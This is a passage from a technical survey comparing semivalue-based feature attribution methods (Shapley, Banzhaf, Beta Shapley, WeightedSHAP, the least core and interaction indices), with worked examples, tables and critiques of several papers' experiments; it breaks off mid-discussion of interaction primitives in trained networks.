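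- feature 1: ½[2.1 + (−0.5 + 3.8)] = 2.7
- feature 2: ½[−3.8 + (−0.5 − 2.1)] = −3.2

Shapley ranks feature 2 first because its value of 3.2 is larger than feature 1's value of 2.7. But revealing feature 2 alone leaves an error of 3.3, while revealing feature 1 alone leaves an error of 2.6, so AUP favours feature 1. For this input, a schedule ranks feature 1 first only if γ(2) is above about 0.71. Beta(1,4) and leave-one-out pass this threshold, but Beta(1,2) and Shapley don't.

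Kwon and Zou found a sizeable region of such inputs in each of the four cases they examined, and the region grew with the correlation. They describe Shapley as suboptimal in these regions. With two features, though, the error after revealing one is exactly the absolute leave-one-out score of the other:

|v(N) − v({1})| = |leave-one-out score of feature 2|

Minimising AUP therefore means revealing the feature with the larger leave-one-out score first. This is true for any model and any removal rule, so the two-feature examples show only that Shapley can disagree with leave-one-out, not that leave-one-out gives the better explanation. For the input (1, −2), revealing neither feature gives an expected output of 0, which is only 0.5 from the prediction. The features offset each other, and AUP penalises revealing either one first.

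### Large contexts and estimation error

AUP no longer reduces to leave-one-out when there are many features. Kwon and Zou tested 100 equally correlated features, only 20 of which directly affected the outcome. With exact values, leave-one-out recovered the predictions faster than Shapley, which recovered them faster than contributions to the empty context. The gap between leave-one-out and Shapley was wider at a correlation of 0.6 than at 0.2.

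WeightedSHAP explicitly notes that this reverses Beta Shapley's recommendation for training data. Small contexts work best for finding wrong labels, but large contexts can give a better signal about features. An explanation of one prediction concerns a complete input, where all the other features are present. In a large context, a feature also gets little credit if others already supply its information, which matters when the goal is to recover the prediction from few features.

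Leave-one-out estimates had the largest error relative to the true scores, so Kwon and Zou don't simply use leave-one-out. Averaging over context sizes loses some signal but reduces this error. At a correlation of 0.6, Kwon and Zou's estimates gave the following results on 100 test inputs.

| Method | AUP | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.49 | 9.23 |
| Shapley | 1.65 | 6.16 |
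| WeightedSHAP | 0.77 | 7.90 |

Leave-one-out uses one context per feature, so it has no sampling error, and its estimation errors must come from the neural network that estimates the conditional values. If the removal rule replaces features with fixed values, no such network is necessary, and n + 1 runs of the model give the exact leave-one-out scores. The 80 features with no direct effect also have true leave-one-out scores close to zero, so a relative measure makes even tiny errors on them look large. Averaging over coalition sizes may still help when conditional values are hard to estimate, but this experiment gives little reason to average when they are exact.

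### Results on real data

Kwon and Zou compared WeightedSHAP with Shapley and with marginal contribution feature importance, an earlier axiomatic method, on four regression datasets and eight classification datasets, one of which was synthetic. They explained gradient-boosted trees and, in further experiments, linear models. They also tripled the number of features in each real dataset by adding columns correlated with the original ones but not directly related to the outcome. This setting favours methods that give little credit to redundant features.

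WeightedSHAP recovered the models' predictions with smaller errors than both baselines. Its AUP could not have been worse than Shapley's, because Shapley is one of the candidates and the method keeps the candidate with the lowest AUP for each input. Kwon and Zou present this as a guarantee, but it also means that a lower AUP is not evidence for the chosen schedule. Even if the candidates produced random rankings, the best of 12 would usually have a lower AUP than any given one. A stricter test would be to choose the schedule on some inputs and measure its AUP on others.

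They also measured how well the partly revealed inputs predicted the true outcomes, which the selection didn't optimise directly. On airfoil, a dataset about aircraft noise, WeightedSHAP reached a mean squared error of 0.53 after revealing ten features, and Shapley didn't reach this level with any number of features. On fraud, WeightedSHAP reached an AUC of 0.995 with 14 features, again higher than Shapley at any point. (An AUC of 1 means that the scores separate the two classes perfectly.)

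These gains may be useful for selecting features, but they don't make WeightedSHAP a more faithful account of what the model did with all the features. Both methods eventually reveal every feature and arrive at the same complete input. If Shapley never reached 0.53, the complete input didn't either, so the model predicted the outcomes better from WeightedSHAP's partial inputs than from the complete ones.

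Kwon and Zou accept that researchers have no agreed measure of a good attribution. They also selected schedules with other measures, including one that favors schedules for which removing the most important features first changes the output a lot. WeightedSHAP did better than the baselines in most of these tests too. They argue that users should choose the measure that fits their purpose, which is a fair reply when the purpose is specific, such as finding the few features that best recover a prediction. But the scores then show how useful the features are for that measure, and a user who changes the measure may get a different explanation of the same prediction.

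### Comparing scores between predictions

Selecting a separate schedule for each input also makes scores hard to compare. Suppose income and debt have a joint effect of 10 on the outputs for two loan applicants whose other features differ. Income receives 0.59 from this interaction if the first applicant's explanation uses Beta(16,1), and 9.70 if the second's uses Beta(1,32). Someone comparing the two explanations would think income mattered much more for the second applicant, although its role in this interaction was the same for both. Averaging such scores over a dataset to measure a feature's overall importance would mix different discounts.

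Each WeightedSHAP explanation uses the weights of some semivalue, but the procedure as a whole is generally not a semivalue. It satisfies symmetry and the dummy axiom, but like rescaled Banzhaf scores, it violates linearity because the weights depend on v.

A simple remedy is to choose one schedule for the whole dataset, such as the one with the lowest average AUP on a separate set of inputs. Scores would then be comparable, the method would be linear again, and users could report the discount alongside the explanation, but some individual predictions would have a higher AUP.

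### Estimating scores under any weights

Practical difficulties with Beta weights are easier to answer. Wang and Jia reported that the weights became numerically unstable at around 1,000 training points or more. The cause is easy to see from the formula. With 1,000 points, Beta(16,1) gives a single context of 499 points a weight of less than 10^−305, close to the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. But there are about 10^299 such contexts, and the total weight W(s) on a context size is a manageable number. We can compute it without ever forming the tiny weights by starting from the empty context and applying

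W(s + 1)/W(s) = (n − 1 − s)(β + s) / [(s + 1)(α + n − s − 2)]

An implementation can also avoid computing the weights by drawing t from the Beta distribution and including each of the other points with probability t. The instability therefore comes from the implementation and is not an argument against Beta schedules.

Sampling error is a separate problem, and newer estimators have reduced it considerably. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, extend the Banzhaf estimator's sample reuse to any size weights. They fit a linear model or decision trees, f, to the sampled values of v and compute the scores of f exactly. They then estimate the scores of the remainder, v − f, by sample reuse and add them to the scores of f, which is valid because the scores are linear in v. If f fits well, the remainder is small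 and so is its sampling error. Fitting f on one part of the sample and estimating the remainder's scores on another keeps the estimates unbiased.

Witter and colleagues tested 12 schedules on datasets with at least 30 features, using 40 evaluations of v per feature. The best earlier method, the sampler from *WeightedSHAP*, had a relative squared error of 0.060, averaged over the schedules. Their method's error was 0.00085 with a linear fit and 0.00015 with trees, about 390 times smaller than the sampler's. The models they explained were random forests, which may favour a fit with trees, but the linear fit still reduced the error by a factor of 70. They didn't test schedules such as Beta(4,1) or Beta(16,1), and all their weighted Banzhaf values had w of at least 0.5. The method also takes v as given, so it can't correct errors in a network that estimates conditional values.

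*FW-Shapley* (Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian, 2025) instead trains a network to produce the scores for Beta schedules directly. Once trained, the network explained 1,000 images in 1.42 seconds, as fast as FastSHAP, an earlier network for Shapley values. It also scored 27 per cent higher than FastSHAP on average in a test that reveals the most important pixels first and measures classification accuracy. For data valuation on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, FW-Shapley took 1.3 minutes after half an hour of training, while a Shapley method that uses nearest neighbours for speed took 456 minutes. The two methods found wrong labels about equally well.

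Each network learns the scores for one choice of α and β, so it uses the same schedule for every image it explains. Panda and colleagues treat large-context schedules as the relevant ones for image features and small-context schedules as those for training data, in line with Kwon and Zou's reversal. Their training objective is only approximately correct because it assumes that neighbouring context sizes have almost the same total weight. Under Beta(1,16), the total weight on contexts of one feature is 16 times that on the empty context. They argue that the error is negligible because these small contexts have so little weight when there are many features. The argument is weaker for a table with ten or twenty columns, where small contexts have a much larger share of the total weight.

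## The case against any single weighting

WeightedSHAP changes the schedule from one input to the next, but each explanation still gives one number per feature. Some critics think this format is the real limitation. A model with ten features has 1,023 dividends besides v(∅), and ten scores can't convey them all, whatever the weights. The schedule partly determines which dividends are lost, but some combinations of them don't affect the scores under any schedule.

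### What every semivalue misses

Every semivalue score is a discounted sum of the order totals L_i(k), so knowing a feature's score under every semivalue is equivalent to knowing those totals. The totals measure how much interaction of each order the feature takes part in, but they don't identify which other features it interacts with.

For n features, the totals at orders 1 to n − 1 contain n(n − 1) independent numbers. Order n has only one group, so all features have the same total, which adds one number. Together, the semivalues give n² − n + 1 independent numbers, a count that Fried credits to earlier work. The value function contains 2^n − 1 numbers if v(∅) is zero.

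| Features | Numbers that all semivalues reveal | Numbers in the value function |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 13 | 15 |
| 10 | 91 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 381 | 1,048,575 |

With three features, nothing is lost. With four, a value function can have large effects that no semivalue detects. Fried gives an example with four non-zero dividends:

- d({1,2}) = d({3,4}) = 1
- d({1,3}) = d({2,4}) = −1

Keeping only features 1 and 2 raises the output by 1, and keeping only 1 and 3 lowers it by 1. But each feature belongs to one pair with a dividend of 1 and one with a dividend of −1, so each feature's dividends sum to zero at every order. Every semivalue therefore gives all four features a score of zero, just as it would if the model ignored its input.

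The four pairs form a ring, 1–2–4–3–1, and their signs alternate around it. Signs can't alternate around a ring of three, so the problem begins with four features. Fried proves that combinations of such rings, sometimes with the same extra features added to all four pairs, account for everything semivalues miss.

Symmetry is another cause, besides averaging. The value function stays the same if we swap feature 1 with 2 and feature 3 with 4, or if we swap 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. Any method that ignores the features' labels must therefore give all four the same score, whether or not it uses marginal contributions. If the scores must also add up to v(N) − v(∅), which is zero here, each score is zero.

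Giving features different weights does help. Fried proves that the weighted Shapley values for all positive weights together determine the whole value function. If feature 2 has a weight of 2 in the ring and the others have weights of 1, feature 1 scores 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, feature 4 scores 1/6 and the other two score zero. But the user needs a reason to favour feature 2, and recovering all the dividends takes many sets of weights.

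### Invisible differences in ordinary models

The ring on its own is an odd model because adding a feature sometimes raises the output and sometimes lowers it. Fried proves that every non-zero value function invisible to semivalues has this property. However, a model in which adding a feature never lowers the output can still contain an invisible part.

For example, let the output be the square of the number of features present. Each of the four features has a dividend of 1, each pair has a dividend of 2, and there are no higher-order interactions. Adding the ring changes the dividends of pairs {1,2} and {3,4} to 3 and those of {1,3} and {2,4} to 1. In both models, adding a feature always raises the output, and every feature scores 1 + 6γ(2), or 4 under Shapley. A user therefore can't learn from the scores that, in the model with the ring, the dividend of {1,2} is three times that of {1,3}.

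A census in the same paper shows how often this happens among yes-or-no rules. With five conditions, there are 7,579 non-constant rules in which meeting another condition never turns a yes into a no. Of these, 2,524, or about a third, have the same scores as at least one other rule under every semivalue. Another 3,285 of the rules are points systems, which add up fixed weights and compare the total with a threshold, and none of them is among the 2,524. Fried conjectures that semivalues always distinguish a points system from every other such rule.

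In data valuation, where scores may determine payments, these differences also make manipulation possible. Fried points out that four contributors can change which of them produce value together without affecting anyone's payment, while three can't.

### How much semivalues can see

To measure the invisible part, Fried lists v(S) for every coalition S as a vector and splits it into two perpendicular parts, one that determines the semivalues and one that has no effect on them. The visibility of a game is the squared length of the first part divided by the squared length of the whole vector. A visibility of 1 means that the semivalues together describe the game completely.

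The measurements use ten-player games. The table gives averages for some of them, along with the result of applying the same calculation to the dividends instead of the coalition values.

| Game | Visibility | Visibility measured on dividends |
|---|---|---|
| Square of the number of players | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Airport costs | 0.996 | 0.919 |
| Bankruptcy | 0.982 | 0.536 |
| Weighted majority vote | 0.904 | 0.639 |
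| One interaction among four players | 0.591 | 0.048 |
| Random values for all coalitions | 0.089 | 0.640 |

The classical games score between 0.90 and 1.00. The random game scores 0.089, the value expected from counting (91/1,023). Fried suggests that the Shapley value has a good record because economists applied it to unusually visible games, and that applications such as feature attribution are likely to be far less visible.

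The figures give little support to the last claim. Fried calls the classical games stylised, and none of the games comes from a trained model. A random game is a poor substitute for a game from a trained model, because it gives unrelated values to coalitions that differ by a single feature. The comparison also depends on what the vector contains. When it contains dividends, the random game is more visible than the bankruptcy game.

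### Ranking features without linearity

Even if the scores miss much of v, they may still rank the features usefully. Li and colleagues examine this for two common tests. The insertion test keeps only the top k features, for each k from 1 to n, and averages the outputs, so a higher result is better. Their deletion test does the same with the bottom k features, so a lower result is better.

They observe that rankings that do well on both tests tend to identify a set S with a high value of

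½ · [v(S) − v(N \ S)]

where N \ S contains all the features outside S. This joint objective rewards a set that produces a high output by itself and leaves a low output when removed. Its connection with the two tests is an empirical observation rather than a theorem.

Li and colleagues then prove that with more than three features, any attribution method that is linear in v has some pair of feature sets for which its scores are no better than random guessing, in the worst case, for deciding which set has the higher joint objective. They add the chance of a correct answer in the worst case where the first set is better to the chance in the worst case where it isn't. Random guessing gives a sum of 1, and no decision rule based on the scores can exceed that.

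A five-feature version of the ring gives a simple example for all semivalues at once. Suppose the four pair effects occur only when feature 5 is present, so that the dividends are

- d({1,2,5}) = d({3,4,5}) = 1
- d({1,3,5}) = d({2,4,5}) = −1

All the order totals are again zero, but the joint objective is ½ for {1,2,5} and −½ for {1,3,5}. Reversing the sign of every dividend makes {1,3,5} the better set but leaves the scores at zero, so we can't tell from the scores which of the two models produced them.

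Li and colleagues propose TreeGrad-Ranker, which optimizes the joint objective directly. It gives each feature its own probability of being present, starting at 1/2, and calculates how fast the expected objective changes with each probability. It then moves the probabilities in the direction that increases the objective and repeats. A feature's score is the average, over all steps, of the rate calculated for its probability.

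After one step, these scores are the Banzhaf values. Later steps put more weight on contexts that include features that increase the objective and exclude features that reduce it. The scores are still weighted averages of marginal contributions, but the weights depend on the model, the input and the particular features in a context. The method satisfies the dummy axiom, never gives a negative score to a feature that never lowers the output, and gives equal scores to features with identical effects. It violates linearity and, in general, efficiency.

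If features 1 and 5 of the five-feature ring are each given a separate effect of 1, every semivalue scores these two features 1 and the other three 0. TreeGrad-Ranker first makes features 1 and 5 more likely to be present, after which feature 2 helps and feature 3 hurts. With large steps, the scores approach 2 for feature 5, 1.5 for feature 1, 0.5 for feature 2 and −0.5 each for features 3 and 4. These scores total 3, which exceeds v(N) = 2, but the ranking is useful because putting feature 2 third, after features 1 and 5, gives an insertion result of 2.0, compared with 1.6 for putting feature 3 there.

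Without the two separate effects, the ring's Banzhaf scores are all zero, so the probabilities stay at 1/2 and TreeGrad-Ranker returns zeros. It also returns zeros when all the signs are reversed, so it can't beat guessing on this pair of sets either. Li and colleagues blame linearity for the unreliability of semivalues, but their nonlinear method fails the same test.

### Ten schedules on nine datasets

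On decision trees, Li and colleagues compared TreeGrad-Ranker with the Banzhaf value and nine Beta Shapley schedules, which ranged from Beta(16,1) to Beta(1,16) and included the Shapley value. They used six classification and three regression datasets and averaged the results over 200 inputs from each. They also included versions that chose the best Beta schedule for each input, much as WeightedSHAP does.

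The Beta schedule that did best on insertion often didn't do best on deletion. A user who cares about both tests may therefore have no single best schedule, even for one model. This is more direct evidence against a universal weighting than the proposition about linear methods, because it comes from trained models.

The advantage of TreeGrad-Ranker itself is less clear. In the abstract, Li and colleagues claim significantly better results on both tests, but in discussing the experiments they claim this only for insertion and call the method competitive on deletion. They present the results as curves without a table of scores, which makes the size of the improvement hard to judge.

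The method also takes more computation. Each step requires two passes through the tree, so the main experiments, with 100 steps, require 200. Computing exact Shapley values for a tree of depth 20 requires only ten such passes. A version with a faster optimiser had nearly converged after ten steps, or 20 passes. For models other than trees, one would normally have to estimate the rates of change from a sample of coalitions at every step.

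Defenders of semivalues can reply that the proposition describes a worst case. It proves that troublesome value functions and feature sets exist but doesn't establish how often they occur in trained models. Also, TreeGrad-Ranker optimises a quantity chosen for its connection to insertion and deletion, so good results on those tests don't show that it gives better explanations in general.

The tests can also disagree with other reasonable measures. In the five-feature example with separate effects, suppose features 5 and 1 come first and we want to choose the third. Feature 2 scores best on the insertion test because it raises the output to 3. The measure in *WeightedSHAP* is based on closeness to the prediction, which is 2, so feature 4 scores best because it leaves the output at 2. Features 2, 3 and 4 tie on the deletion test because they do nothing without feature 5. All three measures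 also depend on the removal rule, since they run the model on incomplete inputs.

### Reporting each order separately

An alternative is to report the order totals without combining them. In the six-feature example, A would have a total of 1 at order one and B a total of 6 at order five. Readers could see why Shapley and Banzhaf rank the two features differently, and could then apply any discount schedule.

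This costs up to n numbers for each feature instead of one, and the high-order totals are hard to estimate. Let r_i(j) be feature i's average marginal contribution to contexts of size j. A given set of k − 1 partners is in a random context of size j with probability C(j, k − 1)/C(n − 1, k − 1). Inverting this relationship gives

L_i(k) = C(n − 1, k − 1) · Σ over j from 0 to k − 1 of (−1)^(k−1−j) · C(k − 1, j) · r_i(j)

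The alternating signs and the large factor in front magnify sampling errors. With 21 features, the factor is 4,845 at order five. If the errors in the averages are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.001, the error in L_i(5) has a standard deviation of about 40.

Reporting the averages r_i(j) avoids this problem. Fried shows that they carry the same information as the order totals, and sampling can estimate them directly. They are also easy to read, since a feature that helps in small contexts and hurts in large ones has averages that change from positive to negative. But neither the averages nor the order totals identify a feature's partners, so the four-feature ring still produces only zeros.

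### Reporting interactions directly

A report has to score groups of features to detect the ring. The most complete option is a list of all the dividends, which Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld call the Möbius score. It shows the four pairs in the ring exactly, but with 20 features it can contain more than a million numbers.

Shorter lists of interactions stop at pairs or triples, so they need a rule for handling larger interactions. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld compare two common rules by writing them as weights on dividends. When the list stops at pairs, the Shapley interaction index gives each pair inside a k-way group 1/(k − 1) of the group's dividend. The Shapley–Taylor index divides the dividend equally among the group's C(k, 2) pairs and leaves single-feature dividends unchanged.

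In the six-feature example, the pair {B, C} scores 6/4 = 1.5 under the first index and 6/10 = 0.6 under the second. The scores of the group's ten pairs therefore add up to 15 under the first index and 6 under the second, from the same dividend of 6. Choosing an interaction index means choosing another discount schedule, for pairs. Neither index shows that the effect requires all five features, since separate pairwise effects could produce the same scores.

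Fried calculates, for ten features, how much one can learn by measuring the average interaction of every group up to a given size, separately for each context size.

| Largest group measured | Numbers revealed, out of 1,023 |
|---|---|
| Single features | 91 |
| Pairs | 336 |
| Triples | 711 |
| Groups of four | 981 |
| Groups of five | 1,023 |

Pairs capture much more of the value function than single features do, but still leave out two thirds of it. A complete account requires groups of up to half the features. These figures are based on the number of possible interactions, so a model with only a few strong interactions may need a much shorter report.

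### The least core

Another alternative is the least core, a solution from cooperative game theory that keeps one score per feature but replaces averaging with constraints. The scores must add up to v(N), with v(∅) set to zero, and the members of every coalition S must together score at least v(S) − ε, where ε is the smallest maximum shortfall that any choice of scores can achieve.

*Seeing Through Distractions* proposes the least core for image regions that help a classifier when little of the object is visible but hurt when the rest of the image is present. Call such a region D and the rest of the image C. The constraints require C to score at least v(C) − ε, so D can score at most

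v(N) − v(C) + ε

The first two terms are D's leave-one-out score, so the least core can't give much credit to a region that lowers the final output unless ε is large. A semivalue can, because its average includes the small contexts where the region helps.

The paper tests this with a classifier for dogs, cats and birds. The researchers put a red marker on every dog image and 30 per cent of cat images, so that the marker became associated with dogs. They explained the cat score on images where the marker helped in weak contexts and hurt in strong ones. The table gives the average score per marker patch for two types of neural network.

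| Network | Least core | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.041 | 0.076 | 0.220 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.221 | 0.355 | 0.419 |

Changing the schedule could also close most of this gap. When the researchers treated the marker as one feature and raised the weighted Banzhaf parameter from 0.2 to 0.8, the average difference from the least core fell from 0.457 to −0.145 for ResNet-50 and from 1.742 to −0.093 for ViT-B/16. *Seeing Through Distractions* objects that a schedule focused on large contexts would miss the help a feature gives in small ones. The objection is reasonable, but the least core can also hide this help by giving the feature a low score.

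The difference also appears in ordinary photographs. For 354 image regions whose effects on ResNet-50's scores changed sign, Shapley gave an average score of 2.34 and the least core 1.26. In a picture of a stove, adding the fire to a strong context lowered the stove score from 9.00 to 7.80, yet the fire scored 3.60 under Shapley and 0.85 under the least core. The researchers selected these regions because the theory predicts a gap when effects change sign. On control regions without sign changes, the least core gave slightly higher scores than Shapley. The experiments have no independent measure of the correct score, so they can't establish which method is right.

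The least core also takes a lot of computation, because each coalition adds a constraint. An image divided into 64 patches has about 1.8 × 10^19 coalitions, and the marker experiment sampled 6,400 of them. *Seeing Through Distractions* cites Kera and colleagues' finding that this kind of sampling can make harmful features harder to identify.

Many sets of scores may satisfy the constraints equally well. In the six-feature example, A must score 1, but B to F can divide their 6 points in any way that leaves no score below zero. B could score 6 and the others 0. The user needs another rule to choose among these solutions, such as minimising the sum of the squared scores, which gives each of B to F 1.2, the same as Shapley.

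This rule gives every feature in the four-feature ring a score of zero. However, the smallest possible shortfall is 1, because features 1 and 2 together produce 1, as do features 3 and 4, while the total available to all four is zero. Publishing the shortfall with the scores would therefore show that the model responds to its input, but not which features interact.

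## Which discounts suit models with high-order interactions

The choice between Shapley and Banzhaf discounts affects exact scores only if the value function has dividends of order three or more. At order k the two discounts differ by 1/k − 1/2^(k−1), which is 0.083 for triples, peaks at 0.1375 for groups of five and then shrinks. A feature's Shapley and Banzhaf scores therefore differ by at most 0.1375 times the sum of the absolute values of its order totals from order three upwards. *ESENSC* (2026) proposes a faster alternative to SHAP and derives a similar result for its own rule. Pairs do not contribute to the gap between that rule's scores and the Shapley values, so the gap is small if the higher-order dividends are small in total.

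We can work out algebraically how a schedule discounts a given kind of interaction, but we have to measure trained models to find out which kinds they contain.

### Conjunction, redundancy and parity

Three simple functions of k features interact in very different ways:

- Conjunction: the output is 1 if all k features are present, and 0 otherwise.
- Redundancy: the output is 1 if at least one of them is present.
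- Parity: the output is 1 if an odd number of them are present.

Any other features in the model have no effect. For a feature i among the k, the other k − 1 are its partners. Each partner is in the context independently with probability t, where t is drawn from the mixing measure μ, and E[…] is the average over μ.

In a conjunction of k features, feature i adds 1 only if its k−1 partners are all present. Its score is E[t^(k−1)], which equals γ(k) because only the whole group has a nonzero dividend. In the six-feature example, features B to F form such a conjunction, worth 6 instead of 1.

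In a redundancy, i adds 1 only if all its partners are absent, so its score is E[(1 − t)^(k−1)]. The dividends give the same answer by a longer route. Every group of m features among the k has a dividend of (−1)^(m−1), which is 1 for single features, −1 for pairs, 1 for triples and so on. Feature i belongs to C(k − 1, m − 1) groups of size m, so its discounted total is

Σ over m from 1 to k of C(k − 1, m − 1) · (−1)^(m−1) · E[t^(m−1)]

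and the binomial theorem turns this into E[(1 − t)^(k−1)].

In a parity function, i adds 1 if an even number of its partners are present and −1 if an odd number are. This contribution is a product with one factor per partner, +1 if the partner is absent and −1 if it is present. When each partner is present with probability t, each factor averages (1 − t) − t = 1 − 2t, so the score is E[(1 − 2t)^(k−1)]. A group of m features has a dividend of (−2)^(m−1), so the full group of five has a dividend of 16, even though the function's output never exceeds 1.

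Under Shapley, t is uniform and the parity score is 1/k for odd k and 0 for even k. Efficiency requires this, since the output for the full set of k features is 1 when k is odd and 0 when it is even. Under Banzhaf, t is always 1/2, so the score is 0 for every k ≥ 2.

Many rules lie between "any one" and "all". If the output is 1 when at least m of the k features are present, i changes it only when exactly m − 1 partners are present, and its score is

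C(k − 1, m − 1) · E[t^(m−1) (1 − t)^(k−m)]

The table gives the score of each feature when k = 5.

| Output is 1 if | Shapley | Banzhaf | Weighted Banzhaf, w = 0.8 | Beta(4,1) | Beta(1,4) | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any one is present | 0.2 | 0.063 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.014 | 0 |
| at least two are | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.026 | 0.286 | 0.057 | 0 |
| at least three are | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.154 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0 |
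| at least four are | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.410 | 0.057 | 0.286 | 0 |
| all five are | 0.2 | 0.063 | 0.410 | 0.014 | 0.5 | 1 |
| an odd number are | 0.2 | 0 | 0.130 | 0.314 | 0.314 | 1 |

In every column, the first five rows add up to 1 apart from rounding, because the five threshold functions sum to the number of features present, and each feature always adds exactly 1 to that number. A schedule can therefore give more credit under one threshold only by giving less under another. Shapley is the only semivalue that divides the credit evenly for every k, because an even division makes γ(k) equal to 1/k. Banzhaf concentrates the credit on the middle thresholds. Schedules that favour large contexts move credit from redundancies to conjunctions, and schedules that favour small contexts do the reverse.

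The conjunction and the redundancy compete for credit, so it is worth adding their scores together:

E[t^(k−1) + (1 − t)^(k−1)]

For k of three or more, the expression inside the brackets has its minimum at t = 1/2. Banzhaf puts all of its probability there, so it gives the two functions less combined credit than any other semivalue, a total of 1/2^(k−2). For k = 5 this is 0.125, compared with 0.4 under Shapley, 0.51 under either Beta schedule and 1 under leave-one-out. The result holds only for semivalues in the strict sense. For example, with exactly five features, a rule that uses only contexts of two features gives neither function any credit.

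### Swapping presence and absence

The same model can produce a conjunction or a redundancy, depending on the input being explained and the values that replace removed features. Suppose a credit model adds six points if an applicant meets five conditions. If the applicant meets all five and removed features are replaced with failing values, the six points are a conjunction. If the applicant fails all five and removed features are replaced with values from an applicant who meets them all, the output includes the six points when all five features are removed and loses them as soon as any one failing value is present. This is a redundancy worth −6.

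| Value | Each condition, successful applicant | Each condition, unsuccessful applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Banzhaf | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| Beta(4,1) | 0.09 | −3 |
| Beta(1,4) | 3 | −0.09 |
| Leave-one-out | 6 | 0 |

Leave-one-out gives each of the unsuccessful applicant's five failures a score of zero, because correcting any one of them alone would not change the refusal. A user who reads the scores as reasons for the refusal would find no reason for it.

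The symmetry holds for every value function. The dual of v is v*(S) = v(N) − v(N \ S). Adding feature i to S changes v* by the same amount as adding i to the other features outside S changes v. If each other feature is in S with probability t, it is outside S with probability 1 − t. Weighted Banzhaf with parameter w therefore gives the same scores on v* as it gives on v with parameter 1 − w, and Beta(α, β) on v* matches Beta(β, α) on v. Any semivalue with a symmetric mixing measure, such as Shapley or Banzhaf, gives the same scores on v and v*. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, use the same swap to treat an "or" interaction as an "and" interaction with the masked and unmasked states exchanged.

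This is a good argument for a symmetric schedule when one system has to explain both acceptances and refusals, but it doesn't single out Shapley. Beta(½,½), which puts more weight on nearly empty and nearly full contexts, gives each member of a five-way conjunction or redundancy 0.27 instead of Shapley's 0.2. An equal mixture of leave-one-out and the feature's effect on its own gives 0.5 in both cases, but it gives the features no credit when the output requires at least two, three or four of the five.

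The replacement values can also change the order of an interaction. Suppose the applicant being explained meets all five conditions and the reference applicant meets two of them. Replacing those two features has no effect, so the five-way conjunction becomes a three-way one, and each of the three remaining conditions gets a Shapley value of 2.

### Order in the Fourier expansion

Even with v fixed, the order of an interaction depends on how one writes v down. Dividends are one choice. Another is the Fourier expansion, which builds v from parity functions:

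v(S) = Σ over T of F(T) · (−1)^(|S ∩ T|)

The factor after F(T) is +1 if S contains an even number of T's members and −1 if it contains an odd number. Adding i to S flips the sign of every term whose T contains i and leaves the rest alone. Averaging over contexts as before gives

score of i = −2 · Σ over T containing i of F(T) · E[(1 − 2t)^(|T|−1)]

Here E[(1 − 2t)^(k−1)] plays the part of the discount. For orders one to five it is

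- 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 for Banzhaf
- 1, 0, 1/3, 0, 1/5 for Shapley
- 1, −1, 1, −1, 1 for leave-one-out

The Banzhaf score is −2F({i}), so in this description it includes the first-order term in full and omits all the others. Its steep discount, which halves the weight of a term with each feature added to the group, therefore depends on using the dividend description.

A conjunction of five features has one non-zero dividend but 32 non-zero Fourier coefficients, each of size 1/32. The Banzhaf value of feature i is twice the size of the coefficient for i alone, or 1/16. A parity function of five features has 31 non-zero dividends but only one non-zero Fourier coefficient apart from the constant.

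The dividend and Fourier expansions are both polynomials in the features' presence, where x_j is 1 if feature j is present and 0 if it isn't. The dividends are the coefficients in powers of x_j, a form Heidari and colleagues call multilinear. The polynomial can also be expanded around another point c, in products of (x_j − c), and a schedule's discount at order k is then E[(t − c)^(k−1)]. Dividends correspond to c = 0 and the Fourier expansion, apart from constant factors, to c = 1/2. With c = w, the weighted Banzhaf value is just a first-order coefficient. Every weighted Banzhaf value therefore discounts interactions geometrically in the expansion around 0 but ignores them completely in the expansion around w. Calling a schedule too steep is thus a weak argument unless one also identifies which functions receive too little credit.

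Changing c can't change a polynomial's degree, so the highest order is the same in every such expansion. If a model has no interactions above order five for one choice of c, it has none for any other. A claim that its interactions are mostly low-order may not hold for every c, because it depends on the sizes of the coefficients. Swapping presence and absence can turn one dividend into 31, but it changes only the signs of Fourier coefficients.

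The Fourier expansion also measures how well a list of scores can summarise v. If all coalitions count equally, the parity functions are uncorrelated, so each coefficient accounts for a separate part of the variance. Marichal and Mathonet's regression result implies that the best additive model has the Banzhaf scores as its slopes. This model captures the first-order part of the variance, which is 5/31, or about 16 per cent, for a conjunction or redundancy of five features, 70 per cent for "at least three of five", and zero for parity. Of these functions, Banzhaf gives the most credit to the threshold function, which is also the one the additive model describes best.

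### Interaction orders in trained vision and text networks

Most evidence that trained networks favour low orders comes from studies that define an interaction's order as the number of features in it, as is done for dividends. In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the image networks VGG-11, VGG-16 and AlexNet, and the text network BERT-Medium. For each image, they used ten randomly chosen patches as the features and replaced masked patches with an average colour. For text, the features were words. The value function was the log-odds of the correct class.

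Cheng and colleagues then added up the strength of all interactions at each order. Before the networks began to overfit, the total fell as the order rose, which they call a decay-shaped distribution. When they kept training until the gap between training and test loss widened, the newly learned interactions had a spindle-shaped distribution, with most of their strength at middle orders. Networks with random initial parameters also had spindle-shaped interactions, which mostly disappeared early in training. Cheng and colleagues conclude that interactions that generalise to new data are mostly of low order.

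The decay is stronger than it looks, because ten features form 252 groups of five but only ten groups of one. If interactions had the same average strength at every order, the totals would form a spindle, widest at order five. If the totals at orders one and five were equal, the average five-way interaction would be about 25 times weaker than the average single effect.

However, these interactions aren't the dividends of v. Cheng and colleagues split v into two parts, describe one with "and" interactions and the other with "or" interactions, and choose the split that minimizes the total size of all interactions. They also drop interactions smaller than 2 per cent of the average difference between the complete and the fully masked input. The method therefore usually finds fewer interactions than there are dividends. For example, a redundancy of five features has 31 dividends but counts as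 one "or" interaction. Because the method uses only ten patches, it also can't find interactions among more than ten.

The split isn't unique. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a function of five yes-or-no features:

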